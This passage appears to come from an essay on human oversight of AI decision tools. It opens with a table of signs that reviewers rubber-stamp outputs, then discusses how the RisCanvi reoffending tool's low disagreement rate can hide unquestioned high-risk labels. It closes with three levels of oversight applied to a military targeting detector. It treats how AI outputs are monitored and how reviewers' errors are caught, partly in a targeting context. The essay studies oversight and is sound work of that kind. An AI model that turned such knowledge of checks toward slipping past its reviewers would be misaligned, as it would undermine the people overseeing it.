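| Nobody opens the source records | The summary has replaced the evidence | The first screen already shows the originals | Test with a summary that contradicts its source |
| Delays stop late in the day | Reviewers are filling a quota of strikes | Doubtful cases arrive in the morning | Compare days with and without a quota |

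Officials quote the rejection rate more readily than any other figure, but it is easy to misread. Agudo and colleagues cite the case of RisCanvi, a tool that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time, although fewer than one in five of the prisoners it classed as high risk went on to reoffend. However, the disagreement rate covers all the tool's assessments, not just the high-risk ones. If most prisoners are low risk and the tool is right about them, officials could be right to disagree with it rarely overall and still be failing to question its high-risk labels. A headquarters should therefore report rejections separately for dangerous and trivial recommendations.

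An individual reviewer can do little about a problem that appears only in the totals. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes three levels of oversight for software that screens job applicants. At the first, a person can set aside the AI's evaluation of an applicant and judge independently. The second monitors the whole system and can switch the evaluation off, and the third checks compliance and can also stop it. In a headquarters, a reviewer who doubts that the shed is a target can take it off the list. If inserted errors show that her whole shift is failing to spot farm machinery, an officer outside the targeting staff needs the authority to suspend the detector that night, without waiting for the commander who wants the targets.
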